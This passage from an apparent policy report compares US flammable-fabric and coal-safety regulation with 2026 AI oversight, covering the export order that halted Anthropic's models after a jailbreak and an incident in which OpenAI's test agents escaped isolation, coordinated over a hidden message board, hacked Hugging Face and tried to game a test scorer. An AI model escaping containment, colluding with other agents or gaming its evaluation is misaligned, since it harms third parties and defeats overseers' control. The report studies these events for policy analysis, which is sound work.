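### Why one laboratory waited so much longer

The biggest difference was what each industry stood to lose. Parents who feared tetanus refused antitoxin, so the companies lost customers and wanted the government to vouch for them. People kept buying coal after a mine explosion, so safety rules would raise an owner's costs without increasing sales, and owners with the worst mines had the most to lose from enforcement. The makers of biologics also faced the possibility that the government would make the medicines itself, which was worse for them than regulation,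 while coal companies could usually expect the government to leave them alone.

The number of businesses mattered too. The Public Health Service initially licensed eight American manufacturers, and a few inspectors could visit them all, but there were thousands of coal mines. A laboratory can approve an explosive once and keep a sample, while a mine needs repeated inspection because conditions underground change as miners cut forward.

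The Constitution was another obstacle. Congress could regulate goods that crossed state lines, such as antitoxin, but the Supreme Court treated mining as local production and struck down a federal coal law partly on that ground as late as 1936. The Court changed its approach in 1937, and the first federal inspection law for coal mines followed in 1941. This timing suggests that the legal barrier was real. However, Congress could probably have banned interstate shipments of untested explosives for coal mines much earlier, and it did not. The constitutional barrier also does not explain why the 1941 law had no penalties.

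The Bureau was also close to the companies whose mines it was trying to improve. It helped them produce more efficiently as well as more safely, and before 1941 its engineers could enter a mine only with the owner's permission, so it had good reasons to avoid a public fight. In 1973 the Interior Department moved enforcement to a separate agency to avoid the appearance of a conflict with the Bureau's work for the mining industry. Closeness alone does not prevent a mandate, since the Hygienic Laboratory had also helped its industry, but in that case the leading companies were asking for a mandate in 1902.

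### Did the Bureau delay a mandate?

Politicians can cite a voluntary body when people demand a law, as they could with Britain's drug committee in the 1960s, and there is a similar worry about AI institutes. The Bureau's history fits this pattern. After the worst month in American coal mining history, Congress created an agency that mine owners could accept, and federal inspectors gained the right to enter mines only thirty-one years later.

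For the early decades, however, the delay probably had little to do with the Bureau. The Bureau could have prevented a stronger law only if a federal mandate had a real chance of passing in 1910, and the Supreme Court's view of mining makes that unlikely. Pressure for compulsory rules also shifted to the states, where legislators could act. Illinois, for example, tightened its law after a fire at the Cherry mine killed 259 people in November 1909.

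The charge is more convincing for the 1940s. The constitutional obstacle had mostly gone, and the Bureau knew enough to write detailed safety rules. Congress still chose inspection without enforcement in 1941, and made much the same choice after Centralia. It could claim to have acted because federal inspectors were in the mines, while owners remained free to ignore the inspectors' findings. But the inspectors' reports also gave the miners' union a stronger argument for penalties, by documenting hazards that owners had left uncorrected.

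An official of the Public Health Service later said of the Biologics Control Act that "this new law substituted rather regulation than manufacture". Licensing had prevented a more drastic federal role, as the companies wanted, but it did not stop state production, which Massachusetts went on to expand. A government laboratory can therefore make a moderate measure practical and so weaken the case for a stronger one, even when the moderate measure is compulsory and works well.

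## Flammable clothing: a voluntary test written into law in 1953

In June 1953 Congress banned clothing that burned dangerously fast, and it defined "dangerously fast" by a voluntary standard that had been in effect for only five months. The law targeted a few notorious fabrics, above all brushed rayon. But brushed cotton, then the usual material for children's winter pyjamas, passed the standard's test, and the law gave nobody the power to replace that test.

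### Torch sweaters and cowboy suits

Manufacturers brushed rayon to raise a soft nap of loose fibres. Because air surrounded the fibres, a small flame could flash across the whole surface in about a second, and people called sweaters made from the cloth "torch sweaters". Children's costumes were the other notorious product. The CPSC, which now enforces the law, mentions cowboy chaps in its summary, *Flammable Fabrics Act*. *The Flammable Fabrics Act and Strict Liability in Tort* (Campbell and Vargo, 1976) cites lawsuits over a seven-year-old boy who burned to death in a cowboy suit and over a woman's "exploding" dress, which a manufacturer had stiffened with a chemical also used in gunpowder. How many people died in such fires in the 1940s is unclear, and Congress gave no department the job of reporting on them until 1967.

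The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), the government laboratory now called NIST and the parent body of CAISI, had been issuing advice on flameproofing since 1936, according to *Flameproofing of Textiles* (Sandholzer, 1946). It had also developed its own flammability test, in which staff laid a strip of fabric flat, lit one end and timed the flame over ten inches. A fabric that burned the distance in under ten seconds counted as hazardous. *Methods of Testing Fabrics for Hazardous Flammability*, Rountree's comparison of four tests, made at NBS in 1954, cites House hearings of March 1947 for that limit. The government therefore seems to have had a usable test six years before the 1953 law.

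Congress chose a different test. Two trade groups, the American Association of Textile Chemists and Colorists and the National Retail Dry Goods Association, developed it with advice from NBS. The Commerce Department published it as Commercial Standard 191-53, effective 30 January 1953. The department described it as a "recorded voluntary standard of the trade", so mills could ignore it until Congress wrote it into law.

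### How the test worked

A laboratory cut strips of fabric two inches by six, dried them in an oven for half an hour and let them cool in a sealed, dry container. It brushed any fabric with a raised surface to lift the fibres. It then mounted each strip at 45 degrees in a draught-free cabinet and touched a flame five-eighths of an inch long to the surface near the lower end for one second. If the fabric caught fire, the flame climbed five inches and burned through a thread, which stopped a clock.

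A plain fabric failed if the flame covered the five inches in less than four seconds. A fabric with a raised surface failed only if the flame spread that fast and the flash across the nap also set fire to the cloth underneath. A fabric passed if it did not catch fire within the one second.

In 1965, NBS researchers Sandholzer and Vaishnav ran the test on about fifty clothing and bedding fabrics and reported the results in *Review of Fabric Flammability Test Methods*. Some of those results show where the legal limit fell.

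| Fabric | Time to burn five inches | Position under the law in 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Brushed-rayon torch sweater | 0.9 seconds | Banned |
| Cotton baby blankets (two samples) | 0.9 and 1.1 seconds | Legal, because blankets were not clothing |
| Rayon chiffon | 2.9 seconds | Banned |
| Cotton organdy, a sheer fabric | 3.9 seconds | Legal after Congress relaxed the limit in 1954 |
| Cotton batiste, a light plain fabric | 7.8 seconds | Legal |
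| Cotton flannelette | Did not catch fire in one second | Legal |

The test was less severe than many real accidents. Rountree noted that dry fabric hanging upright is generally agreed to be the most dangerous case, because it burns faster than fabric at an angle. In her experiments, oven-dried cotton flannel burned about twice as fast upright as it did at 45 degrees. Clothes also often catch fire at a hem or cuff, where they burn more readily than on a flat surface. The batiste in the table took only 3.6 seconds when Sandholzer and Vaishnav lit it at the edge.

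The standard stated some of its own limits. Its text, which New York State reproduces in its labour rules as *Flammability of Clothing Textiles*, listed four sources of danger: how easily a fabric ignites, how fast it burns, how intense the flame is, and how the garment is designed. The instrument could measure only the first two.

### The test becomes law

Under the *Flammable Fabrics Act* (1953), a fabric was "so highly flammable as to be dangerous" if it burned rapidly and intensely in this test. The FTC could inspect and test garments, seize them through the courts and seek injunctions. Anyone who wilfully broke the law risked a fine of up to $5,000 or a year in prison. Nobody had to submit a fabric to the government before selling it, and a shop was safe from prosecution if it had received in good faith a supplier's guarantee that the fabric had passed.

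If the Commerce Secretary thought the test was inadequate, the Act allowed him only to report this to Congress and propose new legislation. NBS could develop a better test, but neither NBS nor the Secretary could put it into force.

The FTC's chairman, James Mead, had warned the House about the test in March 1953, before the Act passed. He said that the standard called for washing and dry-cleaning the sample before the test, whereas the torch sweaters in the FTC's cases had caught fire before anyone washed them. He also said that the Commerce Department's publication of the standard did not mean that the department or NBS had found it adequate to protect the public. Congress therefore knew that it was adopting a trade agreement rather than a government laboratory's judgement.

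The first change weakened the test. On 23 August 1954, less than two months after the Act took effect, Congress lowered the limit for plain fabrics from 4 seconds to 3.5. According to Campbell and Vargo, the purpose was to save 250 million yards of sheer fabric from the ban. Congress could evidently amend the test quickly when the trade wanted it to, but it did not substantially tighten the rules for another thirteen years. In 1963 the FTC tried to bring baby blankets under the Act, but concluded that they were not clothing.

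### Fabrics that passed and still burned people

In December 1969 four-year-old Lee Ann Gryc reached across an electric stove in Minnesota to turn off a timer, and her flannelette pyjamas caught fire. She suffered second- and third-degree burns over a fifth of her body. According to the Supreme Court of Minnesota's decision in *Gryc v. Dayton-Hudson Corp* (1980), the cloth had passed the federal test because it did not ignite within one second. When testers held the flame to it for longer, it ignited after an average of 1.8 seconds. The court also heard that newspaper passed the federal test with a margin of 48 per cent. An expert for the family filmed a copy of the pyjamas on a mannequin, and the front burned from hem to neck in four to five seconds.

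The manufacturer, Riegel Textile, knew about the danger. A senior official wrote in 1956 that the company was sitting on "somewhat of a powder keg" with its flannelette. In 1968 another wrote that trials of flame-retardant flannelette had gone well but that, because of the cost, Riegel would not use the treatment until federal law required it. The company's experts told the court that such treatments ruined the cloth, which is hard to reconcile with the 1968 letter. The jury awarded $750,000 in compensation and $1 million in punitive damages, and the court upheld both. Complying with the Act did not protect Riegel from a lawsuit, but it had allowed the company to sell the cloth legally.

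By then the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare had begun collecting clothes from burn cases. In 1968 it reported on 117 garments from 83 cases, nine of them fatal, and every garment had passed the test. In 1970 it reported the same result for 230 garments from 159 cases, seventeen of them fatal.

These studies show that people were still burning to death in clothes that the law allowed. They do not prove that the Act had failed at its original task, because if it had removed every fabric that failed the test, all the garments in later fires would have been ones that passed. The number of deaths is uncertain. The department estimated that burns associated with flammable fabrics killed 3,000 to 5,000 people a year, while the National Center for Health Statistics later counted 517 deaths from clothing that caught fire. The larger estimate may include fires that began in bedding or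 furniture.

NBS did not anticipate the problem. Sandholzer and Vaishnav wrote in 1965 that the Act was generally considered effective. They knew from earlier studies that most clothing fires did not involve unusually flammable fabrics, but they concluded that carelessness or inexperience caused most accidents and that a tighter test might do little good. They also wrote that NBS had no facilities for collecting accident data. Three years later, the Commerce Department cited the burn cases when it called the test "technically inadequate to protect the public".

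### The 1967 amendments and children's sleepwear

Congress amended the Act in December 1967. The amendment let the Commerce Secretary set and change standards without new legislation, and it extended the law to hats, gloves, carpets, bedding and other furnishings. It also let the department pay for research and test development, which the department assigned to NBS. The old clothing test stayed in force until a new standard replaced it.

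The new procedure was slow. The department had to announce that a standard might be needed, invite comments, publish a proposal, invite more comments, consult an advisory committee and then normally wait a year before the rule took effect. It issued its first new standard, for carpets, in April 1970. A national commission on product safety partly blamed the procedure for the delay, while the department said it had needed the time to develop sound tests. Both explanations are plausible, since NBS was starting much of this research almost from nothing.

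Children's sleepwear came next because of the injury data. The National Bureau of Standards' *Flame Resistant Textile Standards in the United States of America*, a paper from November 1970 with a later supplement, reports that children's nightwear, underwear and dresses appeared in burn cases far more often than chance would predict. NBS reasoned that nobody can teach very young children to avoid fire, so their clothes had to protect them very well.

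The test that the department proposed that month checked whether a fabric would stop burning, which the 1953 test had not done. A laboratory would hang a dry strip vertically, apply a flame for three seconds and measure how far the charring spread. The fabric had to pass both when new and after 50 washes, and any material that melted and dripped off could burn only for a limited time. The department received more than 200 comments and issued the final standard for smaller sizes in 1971. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which took over the Act in 1973, extended much the same rules to sizes 7 to 14 in 1974.

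Untreated flannelette like Lee Ann Gryc's would almost certainly have failed such a test. In a film shown at her trial, treated flannelette charred but did not flame during 30 seconds against a heat source. But the new standard covered only a small part of the problem. Nearly 60 per cent of the youngest children in the department's burn cases were not wearing sleepwear. In a separate set of more than 3,500 cases, the standard would have applied to fewer than 3 per cent.

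### What remains of the 1953 test

The 1953 test still sets the legal minimum for most clothing sold in the United States. Laboratories still mount the fabric at 45 degrees, apply a flame for one second and time how long it takes to spread five inches. A plain fabric still fails if this takes less than 3.5 seconds. In 1975 the Consumer Product Safety Commission told its staff to study whether a test like the one for sleepwear could apply to other clothes. A federal audit, *Improvements Needed in Administering the Flammable Fabrics Act* (1978), criticized the agency for taking too long over standards for clothing.

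The latest revision, the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Standard for the Flammability of Clothing Textiles* (2023), took effect in April 2024. According to a summary by the testing company SGS, *US CPSC Amends Final Rule for 16 CFR 1610* (2024), the revision clarified the wording and replaced outdated equipment but left the criteria for passing unchanged.

### The test, the trade and the statute

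The best defence of the 1953 law is that it dealt with the fabrics that had caused the alarm. Congress had a precise definition that any laboratory could apply, and it passed the Act within five months of the standard taking effect. President Johnson, who wanted the law strengthened in 1967, still credited it with doing much to keep extremely flammable clothing out of shops. Twelve years of case studies found only one burn in which the fabric failed the test. Some of these clothes might have disappeared anyway, because victims were already suing the makers and sellers, but lawsuits come after someone has been hurt. Without a ready test, Congress could have banned "dangerously flammable" clothing and left the FTC and the courts to argue over what that meant.

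The textile trade clearly helped make the law weak. The law's standard described fabrics of normal flammability as "generally accepted by the trade as having no unusual burning characteristics". Popular fabrics were unlikely to fail a test based on what the trade already accepted. In 1954 the trade also got the limit relaxed.

But a test written by NBS alone might not have been much stricter. Its flat test rejected brushed rayon and passed cotton flannel, as the trade's test did. For an upright test, Rountree suggested a limit of a little under eight seconds for a flame to travel ten inches. Her flannel took about fifteen seconds and would have passed, though it was heavier than most pyjama cloth, and a lighter flannel would have come closer to failing. Sandholzer and Vaishnav also compared the federal test with a rival from the National Fire Protection Association, a private safety body,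 and found that the two classified their fifty fabrics almost identically. All these tests judged fabrics mainly by how fast they burned, which made sense for torch sweaters but gave little indication of whether a child's pyjamas would catch fire on a stove and keep burning.

The more serious mistake was to turn a test for unusually dangerous fabrics into the legal definition of dangerous clothing in general. Congress gave the Commerce Secretary no power to correct this, which explains the delay up to 1967. In the decades since, officials could have changed the test for ordinary clothing but did not, probably because of the cost to manufacturers, the slow procedure and public pressure that was weaker than the alarm over children's nightwear.

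A more flexible Act in 1953 would have removed one obstacle but might not have brought a stricter test much sooner. As late as 1965, the government's experts doubted that tightening the test would prevent many burns, and they changed their position only after another department began collecting the burned clothes.

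## The US testing centre CAISI and the 2026 block on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, to switch off its two newest models for every customer worldwide. One of them, Fable 5, stayed off for nearly three weeks. CAISI, the government's voluntary testing centre, belongs to the same department and had staff who knew how to examine such models. But much like its parent body, NIST, with flammable clothing in the 1950s, it could test products but could not put rules into force. Another part of the department, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports, had the power to act.

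### CAISI's resources and standing

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the total at about $15 million, because the centre could also spend half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. By Transformer's figures, UK AISI had almost six times as much money as CAISI and more than three times as many staff. N+ put the funding ratio at about eight to one, apparently because it left out the loan.

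CAISI's strengths were its people and its access to models, though it had no legal right to that access. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had led work on model alignment at OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the centre since the Biden administration, and the agreements of May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI brought the number of developers to five. By then, according to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could measure what the underlying model could do. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies gave feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

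The centre's political standing was much weaker. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, as director and then replaced him with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still being onboarded, while Transformer says the White House removed him four days into the job. A Commerce official confirmed the change. The motive is less certain. Transformer attributes the change partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic but does not name a source. Transformer also reports that in May the department removed the details of the three new testing agreements from its website without explanation.

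Then the centre stopped publishing its assessments. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. The Journal expected CAISI to go on testing internally. The government does not seem to have announced the pause, but Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross about it on 30 June. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he pointed to the centre's published work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In early November, the Associated Press reported that CAISI was still not publishing its research.

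### The executive order of 2 June

The reported reason for the pause was a new executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June. It required agencies to set up a voluntary framework for examining the most capable new models. A developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

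According to MeriTalk, the order says that the framework does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models. A company could therefore decline to take part without violating the order.

According to Budd's letter, under the order the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would develop a classified process for measuring a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. They would also set the threshold at which a model became a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

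According to the Journal's sources, some officials believed the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. There was a reasonable case for involving the NSA, whose cybersecurity expertise Budd praised in the same letter. It is harder to see a technical reason for putting the Treasury in charge of benchmarks instead of CAISI, which had already run more than 40 evaluations. The Journal called the order a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

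### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both ran on the same underlying model. The company considered this model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went on general release with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

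According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got past Fable's safeguards. They used it to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of the researchers' report.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model. This included people in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, that the letter gave no details of the security concern. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries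 Bloomberg's account of the letter, also reports that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, though he did threaten criminal and civil penalties.

The letter was an "is-informed" notice, which privately tells a company that certain exports now need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says Commerce had often sent such letters about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, but never one this broad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the legal grounds were a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a power to require licences where goods might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

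Both grounds were open to challenge. The Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export control. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada soon sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers.

In 1937 the FDA could seize Elixir Sulfanilamide only because the word "elixir" was inaccurate. Commerce's legal grounds in 2026 had similarly little to do with the danger, since export law controls who receives a product, not whether it is safe. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, the letter would have cut off a foreign hospital's security team but left an American criminal with access to Fable. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort them immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone.

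### Who decided, and on what evidence

Lutnick signed the letter, and the other agencies that review export licences did not formally approve it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, confirmed this at a House hearing in July and said no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

Accounts of the politics behind the letter come mostly from unnamed sources. Transformer describes a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. It also cites Politico's list of seven officials who took part in the first discussions, which included Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick and Kessler but nobody from CAISI.

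Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had revealed nothing special. It tested eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders largely agreed. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported that dozens of security practitioners called the restrictions misguided. Anthropic also said it knew of no case of a Fable jailbreak leading to harm, so in Birkland's terms the episode was at most a near miss.

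An unnamed senior official made a different complaint in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blaming the way the company had responded to the problem. Another told Axios in *They screwed us* (2026) that "our hands were tied", while a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. If the decision depended on whether officials trusted Anthropic to fix the fault, testing the model could not have settled it.

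### How access came back

The following Monday, apparently 15 June, Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, according to Transformer. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Commerce Department teams led the technical discussions, and that Cairncross, the NSA, the White House science office and the Treasury's chief information officer also took part.

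On 26 June Lutnick allowed selected organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that the department had evaluated the models' "diversion risks", meaning the danger that they would reach the wrong people. He reserved the right to change the list of organizations at any time. Fable remained under the original restriction.

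Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect the method Amazon had reported. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the method in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for testing.

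OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a less public version of the same process. Semafor reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users the government approved. Mayer Brown describes a 26 June announcement by an unnamed developer, evidently OpenAI, which said it had shown the government its models in advance and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a small group of partners. The company called this a "short-term step" towards wider availability within weeks. According to Axios, OpenAI also said that such reviews were not sustainable. The government later approved the model, and Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved.

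Commerce did not need an export order for GPT-5.6. Companies had just seen what it could do to a product already on sale, and Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June order. Britain's voluntary drug committee had worked in the 1960s partly because companies expected a law if they defied it. The American threat was more immediate but much less predictable, because there was no public rule on what would trigger it.

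### Did CAISI's findings influence the decision?

Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on what happened to Fable and Mythos, but Kessler's testimony suggests otherwise. A congresswoman asked him about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would not confirm or deny it, but said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When she pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said another part of the department, CAISI, was responsible for assessment.

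The evidence about what CAISI did varies in quality.

| CAISI's reported part | When | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fall received a briefing on the model's capabilities | Not stated | Transformer, relaying other reports |
| Staff tested the model | Days before it went offline | Transformer, which says only that this seems to have happened |
| An evaluation supported the order | By 12 June | Kessler's testimony, which pointed to CAISI for assessments |
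| Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials | Apparently 15 June | Transformer |
| Researchers tested the old and new safeguards | By 30 June | Anthropic |

Kessler's on-the-record testimony to Congress is stronger evidence than an unnamed source. But he was answering a suggestion that the order had followed a call from Amazon's chief executive, so he had good reason to present the order as an expert judgement. In S&P Global's account, he also did not say what CAISI had found or that it had recommended any restriction. An official can read a test report and still decide for other reasons, so his testimony and Transformer's reporting could both be accurate.

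Anthropic's account makes Kessler's harder to accept. The company says CAISI researchers tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI already thought this on 12 June, its evaluation would have been a poor reason to pull Fable from the market. The testers may have reached that view only later, during the talks. Or they may have judged the safeguards strong but still worried about the danger of the underlying model, which would explain a restriction on Mythos better than one on Fable. Anthropic may also have overstated their approval. A published assessment could have settled the question, but by then CAISI had reportedly been told to stop publishing.

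Amazon did most of the work of finding the cause, the first of the four uses of testing capacity. The remaining question was whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything they could not get from other models. CAISI was well placed to answer this because it had tested models from several companies, often without their safeguards. It may have given officials an answer in private, but the only detailed public answer came from Anthropic, which had the most to gain from a reassuring one.

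CAISI probably did more to end the restriction than to start it. The order of 12 June would probably have gone out without the centre, because the warning came from Amazon and the legal power belonged to BIS. To lift the restriction, officials needed someone other than Anthropic to check that the new classifier worked, and CAISI's researchers tested it. The NSA was already in the talks and could perhaps have tested it instead, so CAISI may have saved only a few days, though even that would have mattered to companies using Mythos to find flaws in their own systems.

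The contrast with Britain supports the view that CAISI had less influence than its skills deserved. UK AISI helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. Transformer notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Fable and Mythos list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Secrecy may explain part of the difference, because CAISI could have passed its findings to the companies without being named in their documents. But money and staff surely mattered too. UK AISI's better-documented work did not give it any visible influence over the American order.

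### The bills to put CAISI into law

On 25 June, while Fable was still offline, the House Science Committee voted unanimously to advance the AI Security and Innovation Act. The bill, by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would put the centre and its duties into law, so a future administration could not simply drop them. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032.

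Obernolte called that amount insufficient. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to remove a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire, then withdrew both. According to Transformer, a House rule kept the bill within a $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The Science Committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more money and promised to work on the figure as the bill moved forward. The bill calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and whether it needs more powers.

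The plan to put CAISI into statute predates the block on Anthropic. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, included it in a much larger draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which they published on 4 June, eight days before Lutnick's letter. The draft would have given CAISI $100 million in funding and moved it out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department. CAISI would license and oversee private organizations that audit AI developers. Large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, but they would not have to follow its recommendations.

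A different provision of the larger draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. AI safety groups opposed it immediately, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Transformer wrote that this had all but ended the draft's chances in that Congress. The sponsors tried to pass parts of the draft separately.

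The committee's bill would put existing testing work into law, as Congress did with food dyes in 1938 and antibiotics in 1945. Unlike those laws, which made the tests compulsory, the bill would let developers refuse. The block seems to have increased interest in giving CAISI more authority. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the chaotic response to Mythos had helped start the discussions about moving the centre.

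After the committee vote, the bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate. The centre was later renamed CAISSI, but not because of this bill. A separate House bill introduced in November would require reviews of powerful models and give the NSA, not CAISI, access to them.

How large a role CAISI would have in carrying out the voluntary framework was also unclear. Johnson reports in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the White House had raised the centre's profile and treated its work as a key way to identify models that were a real step up in capability. But NDTV notes that CAISI was not among the agencies named in Gold Eagle, a White House programme launched in July to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities. The two reports are compatible if officials wanted CAISI's measurements but preferred other agencies to act on them.

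Fall's resignation became public on 20 July. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over in the meantime. In early November CAISI still had no permanent director.

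## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 and the laws proposed after it

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that works through a long task without step-by-step instructions. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack with their safeguards reduced, and nobody had told the agents to attack another company. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages, although they should have worked in isolation, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. They reached dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI said its models were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and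 Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

The first federal response was much milder than the June order against Anthropic. Revell (2026), in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*, reported on 23 July that the White House was monitoring the incident. The export powers the Commerce Department used in June would have suited this case poorly, because the model that drove the attack was an internal prototype with no customers.

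### Who found the cause

OpenAI held most of the evidence. Hugging Face's staff could see what the agents had done on the company's servers and were already reconstructing it with open-source AI models when OpenAI contacted them. But only OpenAI had the agents' written reasoning, the tasks it had set them and the records of their training. An outside laboratory could not have explained this attack without OpenAI's help, whereas in 1937 the American Medical Association's chemists could identify the poison in Elixir Sulfanilamide from samples of the medicine.

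OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's own part in the attack. Staff began stopping the tests after a security alert on 19 July and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. In late May an internal team had already seen an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or grasp its importance. OpenAI also had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but nobody had applied such monitoring to these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had both testing capacity and complete authority over its own tests, but still failed to stop the agents in time.

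OpenAI (2026) says it brought in CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm, in the early days of its response. CrowdStrike helped check OpenAI's understanding of what the agents had done in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks and how they had affected others. OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, two research organizations that study the risks of advanced AI, to examine the agents' behaviour. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's 37-page technical report and a 91-page report from METR and Redwood came out on the same day, 26 August.

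### What METR and Redwood could see

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days between 29 July and 16 August. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited reasoning (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They could not read it all themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which often made mistakes.

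Their main contribution was a better account of why the agents attacked. OpenAI had said on 21 July that the models went to extreme lengths to find solutions to ExploitGym, the hacking test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mostly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Faults in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible. The agents soon found a way to produce the required answer by cheating, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack was unnecessary.

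The agents kept going after they had the answers, so keeping answers out of reach may not be enough to prevent another attack. OpenAI's August account, which drew partly on the outside investigation, emphasizes impossible tasks much more than its first statement did. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI says it is now training models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken.

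The investigation had large gaps because OpenAI decided its scope. OpenAI limited the period to 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts that the investigators reviewed dated from 7 July or later. This excluded the training runs in May in which agents had first exchanged messages, and the days after 13 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own network. Greenblatt (2026), a summary published the next day, adds that the agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach, and the quality of the company's investigation and planned fixes. A regulator would probably care most about these subjects.

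OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it allowed at most thirty direct quotations from the agents' unedited reasoning. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they estimate was worth about $400,000.

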